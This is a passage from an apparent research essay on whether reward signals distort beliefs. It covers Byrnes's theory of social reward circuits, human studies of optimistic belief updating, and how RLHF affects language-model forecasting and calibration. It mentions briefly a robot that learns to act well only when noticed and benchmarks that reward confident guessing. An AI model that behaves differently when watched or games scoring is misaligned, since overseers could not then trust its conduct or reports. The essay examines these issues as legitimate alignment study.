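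Reward that depends on beliefs also has social advantages. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to be noticed following them. By contrast, a person with Approval Reward can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching, because her reward function, unlike her friends, has access to her thoughts.

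### From Tom's smile to Mira's pleasure

Byrnes proposes a brain circuit for this reward in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Mira's innate circuitry has no representation of Tom or soup, so there must be some way for it to detect her beliefs about him. Byrnes's solution starts with her own feelings.

Long before she meets Tom, Mira's world model groups certain signals from her body into a concept of pleasure. It also learns that pleasure goes with smiling, because she has often noticed the two together. Meanwhile, one of her assessors learns that when this concept is active, her innate pleasure signal is usually on. This association lets the innate circuitry read one of the model's concepts.

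Now Tom looks up from his bowl. Detectors in Mira's brainstem respond to faces, voices and eye contact, and switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). For a fraction of a second, the flag draws her attention away from her own body and to Tom. Her concepts of feelings no longer have to match what she feels, so they take on whatever state best fits her thoughts about Tom. He is smiling, so the concept of pleasure becomes active.

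The assessor responds to this concept as it would if the pleasure were Mira's. Because the flag is on, her innate circuitry registers that someone else seems pleased. Her reaction then depends on whether she sees him as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes identifies with a brief jump in bodily arousal. In simplified form,

reward = friendliness × importance × apparent pleasure

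where friendliness runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. If Tom scores 0.8 for friendliness and 0.5 for importance, a smile worth 1 brings Mira a reward of 0.4, and a wince worth −1 brings −0.4. If she were angry enough for his friendliness to fall to −0.8, the wince would bring 0.4.

So far, this would make Mira want Tom to be happy, whatever the reason. Byrnes calls this part Sympathy Reward. But the circuit responds most strongly when someone meets her eye or speaks to her, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. She therefore also learns to want Tom to be pleased with her, which is Approval Reward. Byrnes once thought people want approval from those they like, but now thinks the other person's importance matters more. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

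Byrnes is much less sure of this circuit than of his general picture of the brain, and calls his examples of social instincts "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the neurons that would carry the flag. To find them, he suggests locating the brainstem's face detector and testing the cells it connects to.

### Why the assessor has to stop learning

The circuit would soon stop working if the assessor kept learning while Mira attended to Tom. When Tom enjoys the bread, the assessor predicts pleasure, but Mira tastes nothing. If the assessor were trained on her own sensations, it would learn that Tom's smile predicts no pleasure for her. If it started by predicting 0.5 units and each such experience reduced its current prediction by a fifth, the prediction would fall to about 0.05 after ten smiles.

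Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy needs no special mechanism. In his view, the brain represents "I am happy" and "Tom is happy" similarly, so a learned estimate of reward for one will tend to spread to the other. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that people easily learn to separate similar things. Tofu and feta look alike, but someone who likes tofu doesn't keep liking feta after finding that it tastes bad. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but would soon learn the difference.

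Byrnes's remedy is to let the pleasure assessor learn only when Mira is attending to her own feelings. When she attends to Tom's, it still produces an output but doesn't learn. The assessor that recognises people learns only while the senses detect a person, according to Byrnes's post on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. It can therefore respond to the thought of an absent friend without learning from his absence to ignore that thought.

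A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that people might value others' happiness because it usually benefits them. For example, a contented parent is more likely to feed a child. If people valued approval only for such benefits, approval would be a much weaker test of whether predictive learning shields beliefs from reward, because imaginary approval brings no food and would lose its appeal. Byrnes doubts that such benefits explain adult kindness, since people drop many childhood habits that stop being useful. Driving was forbidden throughout his childhood, for example, but he started as soon as he was old enough.

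Switching off the assessor's learning preserves Mira's pleasure in Tom's approval, but it doesn't make her belief about his approval accurate. If anything, it keeps a false belief rewarding. An assessor that kept learning would eventually stop rewarding her for his approval, whether real or imagined.

Byrnes describes a related dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If an agent's gut reactions keep learning from some signal of what is good, they may learn its errors, but if they stop learning, they may lose their original meaning as the agent's understanding of the world changes. Suppose Mira learns that Tom smiles when he is nervous. Her world model can correct her belief about what his smile means, and her assessor will then respond to the corrected belief. But if her concept of pleasure changed, an assessor that had stopped learning might respond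 to the wrong thing.

One of Byrnes's thought experiments shows that such a reward can depend on things the agent will never observe. An omnipotent being offers Byrnes's wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that will destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. He could never observe the aliens, and nobody would find out. He wouldn't press it, because believing that he had killed them would feel terrible. Byrnes at first attributed much of this to the pause in learning gut reactions, but he now thinks the important thing is that the reward depends on the belief that the aliens are happy. The pause does not by itself produce kindness, and it can produce phobias.

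### Could people just think "she's happy"?

A reader of Byrnes's account of the circuit objected that it seemed too easy to exploit. Thinking "she's happy" probably activates much the same brain cells as trying to convince yourself she's happy when you know she isn't. If both thoughts brought strong pleasure, the reader argued, people would reward themselves this way all day, and there would be many more psychopaths.

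Byrnes answered that people can't think whatever they want. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston generally can't think that he is scuba-diving off Madagascar, because his senses and knowledge rule it out. If Byrnes knows that Sally is unhappy, he basically can't think that she is happy, at least not directly. He accepts that people try to convince themselves of such things through motivated reasoning and sometimes succeed.

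Another reader suggested that a brain trying to avoid a friend's pain could interrupt the thoughts that lead to it, for example by unlearning the idea of the future or the professional knowledge that let it foresee the harm. Byrnes replied that the reward-driven part of the brain doesn't have these options. People can't teleport even if teleporting would be rewarding, and they can't forget a piece of mathematics just because knowing it has become unpleasant. Only prediction error changes the world model, so reward cannot select what to believe.

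That reply follows from the design, if brains really have it. The appeal to known facts is weaker for approval. Everything the man in Boston sees contradicts the idea that he is underwater, but Mira may have little evidence against the idea that Tom liked the soup. If he called it "interesting", what she knows about him may fit either a compliment or a complaint. She can't simply decide which he meant, but she can spend longer thinking about the possibility that it was a compliment.

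The Madagascar example also leaves out imagination. The man in Boston can imagine diving, though he can't believe he is doing it. Byrnes therefore needs to explain why wishing that Sally were happy doesn't bring the same reward as believing it. He says the two thoughts don't overlap in the right way, but he withholds his full reasons because they involve details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to discuss publicly. Without them, nobody else can check the step that matters most to the objection.

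Byrnes thinks imagined approval brings some reward, though less than real approval. He wouldn't be surprised if some people thought about how others see them 10,000 times a day. When someone important to him praises one of his posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he suspects he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. On this account, people do reward themselves all day, so the first reader was partly right.

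But this doesn't require a false belief. Byrnes did write the post, and the compliment was real. He also thinks the world model learns little or nothing from imagined events, so Mira could enjoy picturing Tom's praise without coming to expect it.

Deliberate self-deception is also hard to start, because Mira can't plan to convince herself that Tom liked the soup without first having the unpleasant thought that he may not have. She is more likely to deceive herself without planning to, by repeatedly returning to whichever memories of the evening feel good.

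### Ways to avoid disapproval

Byrnes concedes that, because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to stop noticing it as well as a reason to help. They can look away, or come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as not quite a person, or as doing fine. Byrnes is more puzzled that people don't always do this than that they sometimes do. Part of his explanation is that people enjoy imagining how compassionate they look, so Approval Reward can keep them from turning away, as can love and involuntary attention.

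The same five responses can protect someone from disapproval. For Mira, they might look like this:

| Response to suffering | Counterpart when Tom dislikes the soup | Effect on her belief about his opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away | She clears the bowls before he can comment | She remains uncertain |
| Seeing an enemy | She decides that he came to spoil the evening | She can still know that he disliked it |
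| Seeing someone unimportant | She decides that he knows nothing about food | She can still know that he disliked it |
| Not quite seeing a person | She thinks of him as just another critic | She can still know that he disliked it |
| Believing that all is well | She takes his wince for a joke | She wrongly thinks that he liked it |

Only the mistake about the wince gives Mira a false belief about Tom's opinion. In the other cases, she avoids learning his opinion or stops caring about it. She may still form other false beliefs, such as that Tom is malicious or has no sense of taste, and a study that measured only how well she judged his opinion of the soup would miss them.

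Clearing the bowls prevents a loss, but it can't give Mira the pleasure of being admired. To get that without improving her cooking, she could spend more time with people who praise it. Byrnes describes people who drift away from friends who disapprove of their interests and find new ones who share them. He suggests that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers for the same reason, and that Approval Reward makes their subordinates more eager to flatter. Mira could then be right that most of her companions admire her cooking, but their admiration would be weak evidence of how good her soup is.

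Eye contact increases arousal, which makes another person's disapproval hurt more. Byrnes suggests that this may be why embarrassed people literally look away or cover their faces. Looking away may make them feel better even when they know exactly what the other person thinks.

### People underestimate how much others like them

People tend to underestimate how much new acquaintances like them. If reward could easily raise beliefs about approval, they should overestimate it instead. In a 2018 study, the psychologist Erica Boothby and colleagues had pairs of strangers talk for a few minutes. Each person then rated how much they liked the other and how much they thought the other liked them. On average, people underestimated how much their partners liked them and had enjoyed their company, which Boothby's team called the liking gap.

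The gap appeared in conversations of various lengths and among members of the public at a personal development workshop. Among first-year students who lived together, it lasted for several months. In 2021, Adam Mastroianni, Boothby and others reported it in small groups and teams. That same year, Wouter Wolf, Amanda Nafe and Michael Tomasello studied 241 children aged 4 to 11 who had just played with a partner. They found a gap from about age five that was larger in older children.

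These results are evidence against any strong tendency to believe that others approve of us because the belief is pleasant. They don't show that people judge approval accurately, or that reward has no effect on the judgement. A modest bias towards flattering beliefs could exist alongside a stronger bias in the other direction.

Attention may have the stronger effect. Observers of the conversations could see signs of liking that the participants missed, apparently because the participants were worrying about what they had said or should say next. Participants also had more negative thoughts about how they had come across than about their partners. Mira may miss Tom's smile because she is wondering whether she talked too much about cumin.

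A smile is also weak evidence of being liked, because people often smile out of politeness. Suppose Mira thinks there is an even chance that a new acquaintance likes her. If 95% of people who like her smile at her, and 80% of those who don't like her also smile, a smile should raise her estimate only to about 54%. She also gets little evidence from people she avoids after a bad first meeting, as in Denrell's account of why bad impressions last.

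Reward might even favour low expectations. In 2017 Geert-Jan Will and colleagues told people whether strangers had approved of them, and repeatedly asked how they felt about themselves. Self-esteem depended on the difference between the approval people expected and the approval they received. If Mira expects Tom to dislike her, his friendliness will pleasantly surprise her and his coldness will hurt less. The liking gap is therefore evidence against a simple preference for flattering beliefs, but it doesn't rule out every influence of reward.

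### People learn more from favourable feedback

Explicit feedback seems to have a different effect. Christoph Korn and colleagues (2012) had people meet face to face and rate one another's character. Participants rated themselves on 80 traits, such as politeness, then saw how the others had rated them, and later rated themselves again. They changed their self-ratings more when the feedback was better than their own rating than when it was worse.

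An invented example shows how this could inflate someone's view of herself. Suppose half of Mira's acquaintances rate her politeness at 7 and half at 3, on a scale from 1 to 8. If she learned equally from both groups, her own rating would settle at 5. If each favourable rating moves her twice as far, relative to its distance from her own, her rating r settles where

2(7 − r) = r − 3

which gives about 5.7. She has taken all the ratings into account but still ends up above their average.

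Korn's team also scanned the participants' brains. The ventral striatum, part of the reward system, was more active when feedback was favourable. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex varied with both how pleasant the feedback was and how far it differed from the participant's own rating. This activity predicted how biased people were. Reward may have changed how strongly they learned from the feedback, which would be direct distortion. But the brain activity could also reflect people thinking longer about pleasant feedback.

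Korn's study measured people's beliefs about their own character after showing them what others thought of it. Mira could accept that her acquaintances rated her politeness at 3 and still conclude that they were wrong. The result is therefore more relevant to her self-image than to her belief about their approval.

In 2014 Korn and colleagues repeated the experiment with German and Chinese participants. The Chinese participants changed their ratings more overall, but both groups learned more from favourable than from unfavourable feedback, whether they were rating themselves or another person. A wish to be admired can't easily explain why people would accept praise of someone else more readily than criticism. Participants might assume that most people have good characters, which would make criticism seem less believable, or they might simply want to think well of someone they have just met.

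Not everyone shows the bias. In 2016 Korn's team compared 22 people with borderline personality disorder, which often involves an unstable and negative view of oneself, with 81 healthy people. The patients learned more than the healthy participants from unfavourable feedback about themselves but responded normally to feedback about others. In a 2017 study by Leonie Koban and colleagues, people gave a speech and received ratings from judges. Good feedback changed how the 35 healthy participants felt about themselves more than bad feedback did, but this was not true of the 21 participants with social anxiety disorder.

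Stendel (2025), in *Social, Neural, and Computational Mechanisms of Self-Evaluation*, found a related pattern when people compared themselves with others. A change in how people accumulated evidence for positive views of themselves, and to a lesser degree for negative ones, best explained the negative self-evaluations of those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression. People with social anxiety fear disapproval and presumably want approval at least as much as anyone else. If wanting approval were enough to make people believe they had it, people with social anxiety should be among the most confident that others like them.

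## Whether people update their beliefs toward what they want

Even if wanting approval isn't enough to make people believe they have it, desire might still bias their beliefs slightly. Studies involving illness, intelligence, money and electric shocks have tested for such a bias, but none fully controls what people attend to or think about, so desire could be causing any bias they find indirectly, by changing what people attend to or think about. If a study finds no bias, desire probably isn't distorting beliefs in that task, either directly or indirectly.

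### Comfortable beliefs and justified beliefs

In 2005 the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed a theory of "optimal expectations". People enjoy looking forward to good events and dread bad ones, so their beliefs about the future affect how they feel now. But false beliefs also lead to bad decisions. According to the theory, people hold the beliefs that best balance feeling good against the harm from bad decisions. Oster and colleagues used a model of this kind to explain why people at risk of Huntington's disease are so hopeful.

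In a simple version, let p be the probability that the evidence supports, q the probability that the person believes, a the pleasure of hoping and c the cost of being wrong. She holds the belief that maximises

aq − c(q − p)²

which is

q = p + a/(2c)

Suppose the evidence gives Mira an even chance of singing a solo at the choir's next concert. With a = 0.2 and c = 1, she will put her chance at 60%. Some optimism is always worthwhile in this model, because a very small error does almost no harm. But if errors were 200 times as harmful, her belief would fall to 50.05%.

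*Priors and desires* presents another formal model in which payoffs shift beliefs directly. In its example, an optimist is deciding whether to go on a picnic. Choosing the picnic makes her more confident that the weather will be good, which makes the picnic more attractive. If she stays at home, the weather doesn't affect her payoff, so her belief about it isn't distorted.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda thought people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would seem reasonable to someone with no stake in the matter. In Byrnes's account of motivated reasoning, too, wanting something to be true isn't enough to make someone believe it.

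Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, describes an experiment in which Kunda asked 75 women and 86 men to read an article linking caffeine to a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, who had nothing to fear, the difference was much smaller and went the other way. In a study where the danger sounded modest, heavy consumers were just as convinced as other women. This suggests that the heavy consumers in the first experiment didn't doubt the article just because they had consumed caffeine for years and felt well, since women in the other study could have drawn on the same kind of experience.

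Mele suggests that the threatened women may have looked harder for flaws in the article or read it less carefully. They could have done either without intending to deceive themselves, and both would be indirect distortion.

### Good and bad news about one's own risks

The best-known evidence for a more direct effect comes from Sharot, Korn and Dolan's *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). They asked 19 people in a brain scanner to estimate their chances of experiencing each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the average probability for people like them. In a second session, they estimated all their chances again.

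In one illustration, someone who puts her risk of cancer at 40% and learns that the average is 30% lowers her estimate to 31%, while someone who starts at 10% and learns the same average raises hers only to 14%. Across the experiment, participants changed their estimates by about 0.72 points for each additional point of error when the news was good, but by only 0.33 points when it was bad. All 19 participants showed a difference in this direction.

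Participants remembered good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting can't explain the result. Activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked how far bad news differed from people's estimates, but less closely in very optimistic people. As in Korn's study of social feedback, the brain activity could mean either that people learned less from unwelcome errors or that they thought less about them.

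Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the asymmetry was a statistical artefact. One problem is that a person's own risk can differ from the average. Suppose Mira puts her risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%, because she lives on a quiet street. She then learns that the average is 30%. Her first estimates put her odds of being robbed at a sixth of the average odds, and keeping that ratio lowers her risk to about 6.7%. The news is good, and she is right to lower her estimate. But the standard method compares the 30% with her own 10%, so it counts the news as bad and her update as a move in the wrong direction.

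Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that two earlier studies had asked for both estimates, sorted the news correctly and still found the bias. They said the standard method misclassified only a few cases. In their own later experiment, however, a quarter of the cases they analysed changed category.

Even with correct sorting, perfect reasoning can look lopsided. Suppose Mira's odds of a misfortune are half the average person's. If she thinks the average risk is 40% and learns that it is 30%, her own estimate should fall by 7.4 points, from 25% to 17.6%. If she thinks the average is 20% and learns that it is 30%, her estimate should rise by 6.5 points, from 11.1% to 17.6%. She would seem slightly optimistic without being biased. If her odds were twice the average, she would seem slightly pessimistic.

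Shah and colleagues simulated people whose odds averaged 0.70 times those of others. Garrett and Sharot calculated an average ratio of 1.12 from real participants, and another research group's data gave 1.55, so Garrett and Sharot concluded that Shah's simulation did not describe real people. But averaging ratios can mislead, because ratios of 1/2 and 2 cancel out and yet their average is 1.25. Garrett and Sharot's other comparison is more persuasive. They calculated what each participant should have concluded, and found that people came closer to the correct answer after good news than after bad.

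### Pleasant events and neutral ones

If people update their beliefs toward what they want, they should respond more to news that a misfortune is less likely or that a pleasant event is more likely. Shah and colleagues tested both kinds of event and found that people responded more to downward corrections for both, even though a lower chance of a pleasant event is bad news. Their five experiments showed no evidence of optimistic updating.

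Garrett and Sharot attributed the result to the choice of events. Some, such as receiving a present, were so likely that people could hardly raise their estimates, and the study had used made-up statistics for the pleasant ones. Most of the figures were also low, which leaves more room for downward corrections. Suppose the true figure is 30% and first guesses are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Guesses that are too high miss by 35 points on average, and guesses that are too low miss by 15. If everyone moves halfway to the truth, downward changes will average 17.5 points and upward changes 7.5. The larger downward changes look like optimism about misfortunes and pessimism about pleasant events. Garrett and Sharot found the same pattern in all 1,000 of their simulated experiments, in which the answers were random.

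They then ran a new study with figures centred on 50%. They asked 142 Americans about 54 everyday events in the coming month, using rates based on what other people said had happened to them recently. For unpleasant events, good news moved estimates by 10.66 points on average and bad news by 6.62. For pleasant events, the averages were 8.71 and 7.79. Both differences were statistically significant, but the second was less than one point. The study excluded 56 people whose questionnaires suggested possible depression, so its results describe people with few signs of depression.

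In *Optimism where there is none* (2022), Burton, Harris and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments, with 300 people in all, using events that people neither wanted nor feared. Beliefs still appeared to change asymmetrically, and desire can't explain that asymmetry because people had no preference about the events. They also found that the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis, in ways they could not interpret.

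Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, objected that Burton's figures averaged about 30% on a scale from 0% to 100%, which allows the artefact they had already described. Burton's team had also combined only three of its four experiments. When Garrett and Sharot included the fourth, the bias was no longer significant under three of the four methods in the supplement, although the p-values were 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

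Garrett and Sharot also ran their own experiment, in which 100 people judged events such as buying laundry detergent. Their main analysis found no bias. But one of the other methods made people seem to learn more from downward corrections, and two made them seem to learn more from upward ones. Their main result counts against Burton's, but their data support Burton's warning that different methods can give contradictory answers. FORRT, a project that records replications, lists this experiment as the only attempt to repeat Burton's, so no independent team has settled the matter.

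Optimistic updating, if it is real, varies with circumstances. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 people tested outside the pandemic with 65 tested during it. The first group showed the usual bias, while the second made less use of good news. People presumably wanted good news at least as much during the pandemic, so the size of the bias can't depend only on how much they want it. The researchers think uncertainty about the future mattered more than the appeal of an optimistic outlook.

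### Hints with a known reliability

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by telling people exactly how reliable the evidence is. Suppose Mira thinks there is an even chance that she scored in the top half on an intelligence test. A hint that is right 75% of the time should raise her estimate to 75% if it is favourable and lower it to 25% if it isn't. If she responds more to one kind of hint than the other, she has departed from Bayes' rule, whatever her real score.

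Markus Möbius and colleagues found that people who received feedback about their ability responded more to good news than to bad news. But *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that later studies have had mixed results. People can also find reasons to doubt feedback about their ability. Someone who knows that a hint is wrong a quarter of the time may spend longer thinking about that possibility when the hint is unflattering.

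Money can give people a reason to want a particular answer without involving their opinion of themselves. Kai Barron used two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. A computer chose one of them, and participants were told how likely it was to choose each. They then saw five draws from the chosen urn and estimated which urn it was after each draw. If both urns were equally likely at the start, one blue ball should raise the probability of the mostly blue urn to 62.5%. For some participants, one urn was worth £10 and the other 10 pence.

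Barron found that people responded about equally to good and bad news, and on average close to the way Bayes' rule requires. He also corrected for hedging, which could hide hopeful beliefs. Someone who will get £10 if the blue urn is the right one may understate its probability, so that she earns more for accuracy if it is the wrong one. After this correction, he still found no asymmetry in how people responded to good and bad news.

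The result counts against a general rule that strengthens any belief with a pleasant consequence. It is weaker evidence about beliefs that matter more to people than £10 does. The balls in the urns were also clearly red or blue, which left little room for interpretation.

### Threatened shocks

Engelmann and colleagues tested for wishful thinking about unpleasant outcomes in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants judged which of two kinds of pattern appeared on a screen. One kind brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. This risk depended on the actual pattern, so a wrong answer couldn't prevent a shock. The dangerous kind varied from trial to trial, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

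The researchers measured wishful thinking by subtracting people's accuracy on dangerous patterns from their accuracy on safe ones. Someone who identified 75% of the safe patterns and 65% of the dangerous ones would score 10. People were significantly less accurate on dangerous patterns, whether the threat was a shock or a loss of money. The effect was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart, and it persisted into the later trials.

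Engelmann and colleagues made mistakes more expensive by raising the bonus by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments, people took longer and reported concentrating harder, but they were no more accurate and no less biased. The simple model of optimal expectations predicts that such an increase would almost eliminate the bias. It also predicts that larger threatened losses would increase the bias, but they made people more anxious and had no significant effect on wishful thinking.

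In the fourth experiment, people could look at the pattern for as long as they wanted, so extra effort could give them better evidence. Higher bonuses now reduced the bias, specifically among people who tried harder and became more accurate. This result fits Kunda's view better than it fits optimal expectations. Paying people made them give up a comforting belief only when it led them to evidence that made the belief harder to defend.

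Some of the bias may have been in people's answers rather than their beliefs. Suppose someone sees four out of every five patterns clearly but can't tell whether the fifth is safe or dangerous. If she calls every unclear pattern safe, she will identify all the safe patterns but only 80% of the dangerous ones, for a score of 20. Yet she may believe that each unclear pattern has an even chance of being dangerous. Since either guess is equally likely to win the bonus, even a very large bonus gives her no reason to guess differently. This would also explain why ambiguity increased the effect and useful effort reduced it.

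The fifth experiment makes this explanation less convincing. When the outcomes were gains instead of losses, people leaned away from the answer that promised money, though a habit of giving the pleasanter answer should have made them lean toward it. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that anxiety is an important cause. But anxious people may look for signs of safety in a pattern, and the experiments did not hold their attention constant.

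### Learning faster from good outcomes

A similar asymmetry appears in much simpler tasks. In 2017 Lefebvre, Palminteri and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between abstract symbols that paid different amounts of money. Lebreton and Palminteri (2023), in *Motivated beliefs may root in biased (reinforcement) learning*, explain that a model with two learning rates best described most people's choices. If V is the value that someone expects from a symbol and r is what it pays, the reward prediction error is δ = r − V, and

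new V = V + α₊δ if δ is positive

new V = V + α₋δ if δ is negative

On average, α₊ was larger than α₋. If a symbol pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, V settles around α₊/(α₊ + α₋). If the two rates are equal, V is about 0.5, the correct value. If people learn twice as fast from good outcomes as from bad ones, V is about 0.67.

Lebreton and Palminteri found the same asymmetry in other researchers' experiments, including some with monkeys and rodents and some in which people tried to avoid losses or electric shocks. They suggest that motivated beliefs may come from an asymmetry built into the brain. If so, people could form these beliefs without weighing a belief's comfort against its drawbacks.

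But a habit of repeating choices, called perseverance, can look like unequal learning. Suppose Mira learns equally from good and bad meals but tends to go back to whichever café she visited last. After a bad meal she returns more often than her opinion of the café would justify, as though she had learned little from it. After a good meal she also returns more often than her opinion would justify, as though she had learned a lot. A model without a term for her habit will tend to explain both by making α₊ larger than α₋. To avoid this mistake, researchers can give each option the score

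V + φ × (1 if it was the last choice, otherwise 0)

where φ measures the habit, and check whether two learning rates still improve the model. Zhou, Guo and Yu, in *Devaluation of Unchosen Options*, propose another explanation, in which people lower their estimates of the options they don't choose. This too would keep them loyal to their earlier choices after a disappointment.

People's confidence in their choices is also evidence for unequal learning rates. In a 2023 study, people whose choices showed a larger asymmetry were also more overconfident that they had chosen correctly. Perseverance alone doesn't obviously explain this link, although people might become more confident in a choice because they keep making it.

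The asymmetry, if it is real, affects V, which estimates reward and so belongs to the critic rather than to the model that predicts what people will see. Mira could overvalue a café and still predict correctly how often its soup is cold. Byrnes's argument concerns predictions like the one about the soup. An inflated V would still be a problem for Demski's version of the design, in which the critic is supposed to forecast reward accurately.

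### What people believe and what they report

People can give a biased answer even when their belief is accurate. A 2007 meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl, cited by Engelmann and colleagues, found that desire affected which outcome people predicted, but not how confident they were or what probability they gave. Someone who thinks her team has a 45% chance of winning may still predict a win because she would enjoy being right.

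Payments of up to $50 for accuracy did not correct football fans' overoptimistic predictions about their own team. If the fans had known their predictions were biased, the payments should have reduced the bias, so they may have sincerely believed them. The result doesn't show whether they had ignored bad news, read mostly optimistic coverage or learned in a biased way.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that value affects conscious belief only after the brain has judged the evidence. In his model, the brain first calculates the probability of each possibility by Bayes' rule, without regard to desire. It then unconsciously chooses one to accept, which becomes the person's conscious belief. This choice is based on how good it would be to accept each possibility if it were true and if it were false.

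Suppose the evidence gives Tom a 40% chance of liking Mira's soup. For Mira, accepting that he likes it is worth 10 if he does and 4 if he doesn't. Accepting that he dislikes it is worth 0 if he likes it and 5 if he doesn't. The two choices are worth

he likes it: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

he dislikes it: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3

so she will believe that he likes it, although part of her brain has correctly worked out that he probably doesn't.

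In this model, the consequences of holding a belief can bias it, but merely wanting it to be true has no effect. If Tom's liking the soup brought Mira another 20 points whatever she believed, both choices would gain 8 points and she would choose the same one. Rigoli therefore predicts no general optimism, which he thinks fits the mixed evidence. Approval Reward is a consequence of holding a belief, so in the model approval can bias conscious beliefs even where a wish for money would not.

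Rigoli supports the model with an experiment about a child picking apples in an orchard where some are poisonous. People gave a higher probability that the child would pick a poisonous apple when their estimate could persuade the father to build a fence. Underestimating the danger would then be a serious mistake. But people may have exaggerated their answer as a warning without believing it.

Rigoli's first stage resembles Byrnes's protected world model, and his second resembles a policy that selects which conclusion to adopt. In Rigoli's account, the person sincerely holds that conclusion, so the second stage is more than reporting. A test would need to find behaviour that draws on the first stage alone. For example, if Mira says that Tom likes her soup but orders a pizza in case he doesn't, her world model may be more accurate than her opinion.

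### How large a direct effect could be

In Garrett and Sharot's study of everyday events, good news moved people's estimates more than bad news did, by about 4 points for unpleasant events and 1 point for pleasant ones. If people always learned from good and bad outcomes in those proportions, they would come to put the chance of the better of two equally likely outcomes at about 62% in the first case and 53% in the second. With the 2011 figures of 0.72 and 0.33, they would put it at 69%. Barron's participants, who saw draws with a known meaning and had money at stake, did not respond more to good news than to bad.

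These differences overstate any direct effect of reward on the learning rule if other causes also contributed. One likely cause is what people thought about after seeing the figures. Someone who learns that her risk of a disease is higher than she believed may look for reasons to think she is an exception, such as grandparents who lived to 95. She would have no need to do this if she learned that her risk was lower. People in Sharot's experiment remembered the figures when tested, but the test did not measure which reasons had come to mind.

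Other indirect routes explain some results better than others. Bad news may fade from memory, as Zimmermann found over a month, but that can't explain a bias that appears within an hour, when people remember good and bad news equally well. Treating feelings as evidence doesn't easily explain the shock experiments, because people would then take their dread as a sign that the dangerous pattern had appeared. Selective attention could explain those experiments, since the bias grew when the patterns were ambiguous.

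Researchers could test the role of selective thinking by asking people to spend equal time on reasons why an average does and doesn't apply to them before they estimate their own risk again. If good news still had more effect, with the figures properly centred and the average separated from each person's own risk, direct distortion would become more plausible. At present, Kunda's constraint explains more of the evidence than the idea that people freely choose their beliefs. For example, people can find reasons why they won't get a disease much more easily than they can find a reason why a red ball is blue.

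## Language models trained first by prediction and then by reward

A language model is first trained by self-supervised predictive learning, in which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. To turn the resulting "base model" into a useful assistant, developers usually train it again with reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores become the reward. In newer methods, a program supplies the reward, for example by checking whether the model's code works.

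Unlike Dreamer 4 or the agent in Byrnes's design, a language model has no separate world model. Reward training changes the same weights as predictive training, so it could change what the model represents as true, or only what it outputs. Researchers can rarely distinguish a biased belief from a biased answer in people, but with a language model they can inspect the network's internal activity and compare copies from before and after reward training.

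### When forecasts become actions

Suppose a base model continues the words "Tom tasted the soup and" with praise 30% of the time and a complaint 70% of the time, as in the text it learned from. Raters then score praise one point higher. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from the base model. If β is the weight of this penalty, the ideal result multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With β = 0.5, the probability of praise becomes

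0.3e² / (0.3e² + 0.7) ≈ 0.76

The same formula made the gambling agent count on winning. But 0.76 need not be a false belief about Tom or about stories, because it is how often the model performs an action that people like, whereas the 0.30 was a forecast of text.

If reward turns forecasts into actions, the model should become worse at forecasting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia and recent BBC news. The RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even in conversations with chat assistants. Training both kinds of model further on the same texts did not eliminate the gap. When continuing their own writing, RLHF models gave the likeliest token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. These results show a loss of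 predictive ability, but a model can get worse at predicting how a forum post continues without becoming wrong about the world.

Calibration is closer to belief. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that even small base models are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers. A model trained on people's preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while one trained only to imitate example answers did better. The paper attributes this to prediction and imitation using a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probability matches the true frequency. The logarithmic score that took Mira's belief to 0.30 is another example of a proper loss. Reward isn't the only cause of miscalibration, since base models also became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned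 before answering.

Ordinary scoring rules also reward overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average (0.2) than admitting ignorance.

### Sycophancy

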